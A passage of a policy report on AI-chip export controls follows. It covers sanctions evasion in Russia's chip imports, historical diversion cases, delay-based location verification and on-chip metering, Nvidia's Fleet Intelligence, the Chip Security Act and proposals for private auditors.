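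Traders quickly found new routes around the sanctions on Russia. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records that list the brand of the goods and the seller's country. The share of Russia's imports of Western brands sold by traders in countries that had not imposed sanctions began rising in the second month after the sanctions and reached about 40 percent by mid-2023. Almost a quarter of the imports of Western brands under sanctions involved a combination of product, brand and exporting country that was new to the data.

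Investigators discovered the trade by examining weapons recovered in Ukraine and by buying customs records, but the evidence conflicts on how much Russia still received. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the US Commerce Department estimated in late 2022 that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 percent. It also reported that customs records bought by Reuters showed a sharp rise in the value of Russia's chip imports. If Russia was getting 30 percent as many chips for at least as much money, it was paying more than three times the old price per chip.

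Later studies measured the trade in different ways:

- Chupilkin and colleagues found that direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by around 70 percent. For industrial and dual-use goods, traders in third countries replaced about a fifth of the lost sales by 2023. Russian buyers also switched to brands from countries without sanctions, which made up for another 23 to 40 percent of the fall in imports of Western brands.
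- Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, looked at each type of product separately. For 73 percent of the products on the common list, countries without sanctions fully replaced the lost imports between 2021 and 2023.
- Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, estimated that the embargo cut EU exports of the listed products to Russia by 93 percent. Greater exports from China, India and Turkey offset more of the loss than re-exports of European goods did.
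- Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the total value of Russia's imports of the listed products fell by more than half for an extended period. China now supplies about three quarters of them.

The 73 percent figure weights every product equally, so the total could still fall sharply if nobody replaced a few expensive products. Russia has stopped publishing detailed trade figures, and the KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, warns that relying on reports from Russia's trading partners almost certainly undercounts the trade. Those countries also have a reason to hide sensitive exports. The true fall may therefore be smaller than Risinger and Hilgenstock's figure.

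Every study except Ito's looked at prices, and all three found that Russia paid extra, but the size of the markup depends on the comparison. Chupilkin and colleagues found that prices of Western brands rose about 25 percent more than those of other brands of the same product. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that import prices for the listed products rose 122 percent, and they think exporters' higher profit margins explain most of the rise in Russia's import prices overall.

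Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers around four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of around 300 percent. But Russia's premium across all suppliers was below 50 percent for most of the war, and it already paid Chinese sellers extra in 2021. Russia may also buy better versions of a product than other customers do, and a customs category can combine very cheap and very expensive chips, so not all of the 300 percent is a markup on identical goods.

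The controls cost Western chipmakers little because Russia had bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips before the war. In 2023, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began investigating AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments because their products were repeatedly found in Russian weapons. Its staff report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), called the industry's efforts to improve compliance "abjectly lacking". According to Kharon's *Senate calls out semiconductor industry for weak export control compliance*, the staff report said that some companies made only cursory checks on customers and avoided responsibility for their distributors' actions.

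In December 2023, the US government authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid China, although it rose later.

### How closely AI chips resemble these goods

The four cases differ from one another, and from AI chips, in ways that affect how easily goods can be diverted.

| Goods | Makers | Size and traceability | Support after the sale | Agreement among governments |
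|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and chipmaking tools for the Soviet bloc | Many, in several countries | Often bulky, but hard to follow through front companies | Important for the tools | Common lists, uneven enforcement |
| Toshiba Machine's milling machines | Few | Over 220 tonnes each | Five years of service | Common rules, weak checks |
| Seagate's disk drives | Three | Small, but sold openly to a known buyer | Little | A US rule applied abroad |
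| Commercial chips for Russia | Very many | Tiny, cheap and widely resold | Almost none | Broad, but without China |
| AI chips for China | Nvidia, AMD and a few others | Servers with serial numbers; large clusters need a lot of power | Useful, but not essential | Mainly US rules applied abroad |

AI servers are far easier to smuggle than milling machines. Each nine-axis machine cost about $4.4 million, or $20 per kilogram. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $281,000, the price in one of the Earthmade purchase orders, it is worth over $2,000 per kilogram. At that value, freight is a very small part of the cost, so a smuggler can afford to send the server through several countries. But the milling machines' size alone did not stop Toshiba Machine from exporting them, because nobody checked them against the paperwork.

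The milling machines also needed installation and service, so people at several companies in two countries had to know about the sale. By one account, one of those people exposed it. A data center can install an AI server without the maker's help, but smuggling servers still requires brokers, freight companies and warehouse workers. Any of them might report it, as someone did in the Aperia case.

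Russia needs fewer chips for its weapons than China needs to train leading AI models. A missile uses a small number of processors, many of them cheap, so Russia can keep making weapons even if its imports fall by half. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of expensive accelerators in one place, with enough electricity to run them. Smuggling half as many would roughly double the training time or force the developer to train a smaller model. A cluster of that size is also much easier to find than a box of processors in a weapons factory, but US officials would have no power to remove one they found in China.

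China also has fewer substitutes. No third country sells chips comparable to Nvidia's in large numbers, and Huawei can't yet make enough. Much of Russia's recovery, by contrast, came from Chinese products that replaced European ones, so the high replacement rates in the trade studies are a poor guide to how many Nvidia chips smugglers could bring into China. The one-fifth of lost Western sales that traders rerouted to Russia is a closer comparison, since it measures the same brands reaching the same buyers by another route.

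The Soviet experience is more relevant to Chinese chip production than to smuggling. SMIC could not learn how to make an Nvidia chip with a good yield just by copying it, and Soviet engineers likewise needed Western production equipment as well as IBM's designs. But Chinese companies have bought much of their equipment lawfully, often with the maker's support, which Soviet factories usually lacked. Chinese companies also sell to a large commercial market and can learn from their customers.

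Seagate's position is more like that of a server maker whose rivals refuse suspicious orders than that of Nvidia, which has other customers waiting for its chips.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has common control lists, but members can't veto one another's exports. Adding an item to the lists requires unanimous agreement, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. This gives the United States a strong reason to use the foreign direct product rule instead, as it did with Huawei and then with AI chips. The United States can apply the rule to a factory in Taiwan without every other government's agreement, but it still needs local authorities to inspect warehouses and prosecute sellers abroad, as in the Aperia case.

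## Location checks and other requirements built into chips

US officials can't freely inspect warehouses in Malaysia, but a server in Singapore can send a message to a working AI chip in Malaysia. The time the chip takes to respond puts an upper limit on its distance from the server. Supporters of location verification want every advanced chip sold abroad to be subject to such checks or to regular inspections. Other proposals would go further by building limits on use into the chip itself.

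### How a delay-based check works

The most widely discussed method measures delay, because no signal travels faster than light. It needs a "landmark", which is a trusted server at a known place, and a secret cryptographic key that is different in every chip. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
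3. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can record a reply in advance. The signature stops someone from using a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. The maximum distance is

maximum distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

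The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fiber, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 0.010 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign.

The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. But a reply after 30 milliseconds doesn't show where the chip is, because it could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a busy network. The landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

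With several landmarks, the chip must lie within range of all of them, which narrows the area. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighboring data centers in Johor apart. Light covers 20 miles of fiber and back in a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay in a router affects the estimate.

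IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from a Washington think tank, argues that locating a chip by signal delay is much less precise than using GPS but harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could still take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is. The private line fools the system only if it assumes that signals take the usual detours. A regulator can prevent this by assuming the fastest possible signal, nearly 300,000 km per second for a radio link through air, but a 10-millisecond reply then allows a distance of 1,500 km instead of 1,000. A smuggler can easily slow a reply down, but that doesn't help if the rule requires a fast one.

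### Chips that don't answer, and chips that anyone can rent

A chip can reply to a location check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. The check cannot locate servers while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many smugglers take them. In the Megaspeed case, it could not have shown whether the roughly 50,000 missing GPUs were in China or in storage.

A chip's failure to answer a location check can still be a useful warning if the rules set a deadline for its first reply. In the Super Micro case, the dummy servers that fooled inspectors could not have produced the signed reply that a check requires. The buyer, Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years. If the orders had been spread evenly and the seller had stopped supplying Company-1 after two months without replies, only about $210 million worth would have shipped.

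But chips in lawful use can also fail to respond. If 2 million chips abroad had to respond to a check every month and 1 percent failed to because of repairs, moves or network faults, BIS would have to account for 20,000 chips. It would have to look for patterns, such as a customer whose chips had never responded at all. Some lawful users also keep their servers off the internet for security and would need another kind of check.

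US authorities have hidden trackers in server shipments to try to follow them in transit. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports that five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments, usually in the packaging and in one 2024 case inside the servers. Smugglers know about the trackers and look for them.

A more serious limitation is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. By late 2026, Chinese companies were renting about as much computing power abroad as smugglers had ever brought into China, and every rented chip could have passed a location check.

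A network address is also weak evidence of location. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 restricted B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because Nvidia's monitoring software on the servers was open to outsiders. But Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

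### What needs only software, and what needs new silicon

Recent Nvidia chips already contain the unique keys that a delay-based check needs. Nvidia or AMD would have to write a firmware update and set up the landmarks, but the foundry, packaging firm and server maker would not have to change anything. Avellar and Grunewald include the method among those that companies could put in place within about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $5,000 to $25,000 each. IAPS gave a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years.

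Even $12.5 million is only about 0.01 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so Nvidia could absorb it without raising prices. The estimates leave out the cost of investigating suspicious chips and the work operators would have to do.

Limits on how a chip is used are much harder to build. Ansari describes three designs for on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations and could stop it at a limit:

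- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers. A designer could adapt these counters cheaply, but they exist for debugging, and anyone who can change the firmware can interfere with them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined opponent.
- **Off-switches spread across the chip.** Thousands of small security blocks would each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip needs a new signed license to continue. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. The large number of blocks provides redundancy, but each is physically exposed.
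- **A guarantee processor.** A second processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and check every instruction and piece of data going in or out. Its designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, because its owner could install new rules later. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but a successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

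A location check only shows where a chip is, whereas the last two designs could stop the chip from working. They also need new silicon, so they can't be added to chips already in use. Nvidia or AMD would have to change the chip's design, the foundry would have to make the new version, and for a guarantee processor the packaging firm would have to fit the enclosure.

| Measure | What has to change | Who must act | Time needed | Known cost |
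|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting software | Software on the server | Chip designer and data center operator | Available since May 2026 | Not published |
| Delay-based check | Firmware, plus landmarks | Chip designer | About a year | Under $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |
| Metering with existing counters | Mainly firmware | Chip designer | No firm estimate | Low, but no firm estimate |
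| Off-switches across the chip | New silicon | Chip designer and foundry | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Under 1 percent of the chip's transistors |
| Guarantee processor | New silicon and a tamper-proof enclosure | Chip designer, foundry and packaging firm | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Unknown, including lost speed |

If designers started work in early 2027, chips with secure metering would become common only between mid-2032 and 2035. This timeline may be optimistic because, according to an assessment Ansari cites, no working prototype exists.

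### How little has been tried

There is some evidence that location checks work, but it comes mostly from cooperative conditions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet's tracking is the closest example to use in the field, but the company owns both the chips and the data centers, so it doesn't have to deal with an operator who wants to deceive it.

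No government has yet enforced a location check on exported AI chips, so nobody knows how many smugglers it would catch or deter. CSET instead compared the options with a computer model. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers who made the comparison. The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, GPS and asking owners to mail in chips all failed on security, and some failed on other criteria too.

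The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks did. This is a good reason to start with the cheaper method, though the result depends on the range of costs and evasion rates they assumed. Feldgoise said smugglers would have to spend money to defeat the checks, but called the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable".

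### From optional software to a condition of sale

Nvidia introduced its own optional software for monitoring large numbers of chips, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. An operator installs an open-source program on its servers that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can sign a statement of their identity for it. The software therefore gives weaker evidence about Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

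Nvidia was much less willing to accept a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking mandates in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had already acknowledged that software could report a chip's location, according to AI Frontiers. The disagreement was about whether location reporting would work reliably at scale and whether the law should require it.

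Trade associations wanted proof from a worldwide deployment before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a catch-22 because the associations also opposed such a deployment.

On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. It will also inspect customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, at most about 1 percent of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries.

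Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to an operator that refuses. While its chips are sold out, Nvidia can enforce the requirement at little cost by refusing orders. A neocloud that needs more chips will probably accept the extra work. A smuggler who never intends to install the servers can promise to use the software and then disappear, though Nvidia could refuse the next order.

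### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster joined the Republican Bill Huizenga in sponsoring it in the House. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country.

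The Commerce Department could accept regular inspections or statements from companies instead of delay measurements. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products, and the department would study stronger safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

This flexibility protects users who can't connect their chips to the internet, but it could also weaken the law. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a company could prepare for each visit. The bill's deadline applies to future shipments, so the bill would cover chips already abroad only if someone moved them again.

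The bill doesn't require a remote off-switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that the 2025 draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

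By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final defense package. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, a choice that matters because CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for half a century, so the measure is likely to become law, but as of early December neither chamber had voted on the final package.

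### The H20 backdoor dispute

Chinese authorities raised security objections before any such law existed. On July 31, 2025, shortly after the US government said it would again license H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said US experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

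Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden off-switch would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found security flaws in it. Reber distinguished such hardware from optional software that users control, like a phone's location finder. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence matched that description of optional software when it was introduced, but it fits less well now that some customers will have to use it.

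Chinese officials published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and a tracking proposal in Congress doesn't show that an existing chip has one. Their complaint also suited Beijing's effort to steer companies toward Chinese chips. The dispute is good evidence that a government can use tracking proposals against an American supplier, but weak evidence that buyers would otherwise have rejected the H20 on security grounds.

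### Easier sales or lost customers?

Location checks could let the US government permit more sales, because it could approve a buyer in a risky country and find out later if the chips moved. They could also make existing controls cheaper to enforce, since BIS could send inspectors only to suspicious cases. If a Malaysian cloud company could prove that its earlier chips were still in Malaysia, BIS would have less reason to delay or refuse a license for more chips. But BIS would still need to know who was renting the chips, and it has not promised faster approval in return for location data.

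Critics think the checks could make data centers less secure. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would create a new target for attackers. The China Telecom case gives this argument some support, since outsiders could read data from monitoring software that its operator had left exposed. A delay-based check can reveal much less if the chip returns only a signature and accepts no other commands. Software that streams data to Nvidia's servers gives an attacker more to steal, and a remote license system could let an attacker who obtained the signing keys shut down thousands of chips.

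Buyers might also switch to chips without such features. For now they have few alternatives, since Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. Switching would become more likely if Huawei had chips to export, or if governments in Europe or the Gulf came to see a US-controlled license as a threat to their own data centers. A check that reveals only which country a chip is in would give them much less reason to switch than a license the US government could withdraw.

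### Private auditors

Both kinds of mechanism still require people who can visit sites and examine records. BIS has too few of them, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors. No such system exists for chip exports yet. An auditor could trace a sample of servers through shipping documents, inspect a data center, or check that a seller had properly investigated its customers. Auditors could also examine how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer, which a location check can't measure.

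A sales contract could give an auditor the right to enter a site, whereas US officials usually need the host government's consent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay-based checks continuously, inspecting sites by video from time to time, and visiting those that are high-risk or have suspicious results. Because AI could generate a fake live feed, the auditor would give unexpected instructions during a video inspection, such as opening a particular rack.

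They also suggest that BIS or an auditor could pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a random request for *n* of them includes at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a fifth of the chips missing, ten requests would reveal the problem about 89 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent if only 1 percent were missing, so the method is much better at exposing a front company than a few stolen servers. Data centers already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, so removing a few more should be manageable. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, although CSET judged mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. Someone could, for instance, put a missing chip's serial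 number on another chip, so embassy staff would have to test the chip's cryptographic identity as well as read its label.

Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they inspect choose and pay them, since a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from those who miss obvious violations. It would need fewer inspectors than if it did every inspection itself, but still enough to check the auditors.
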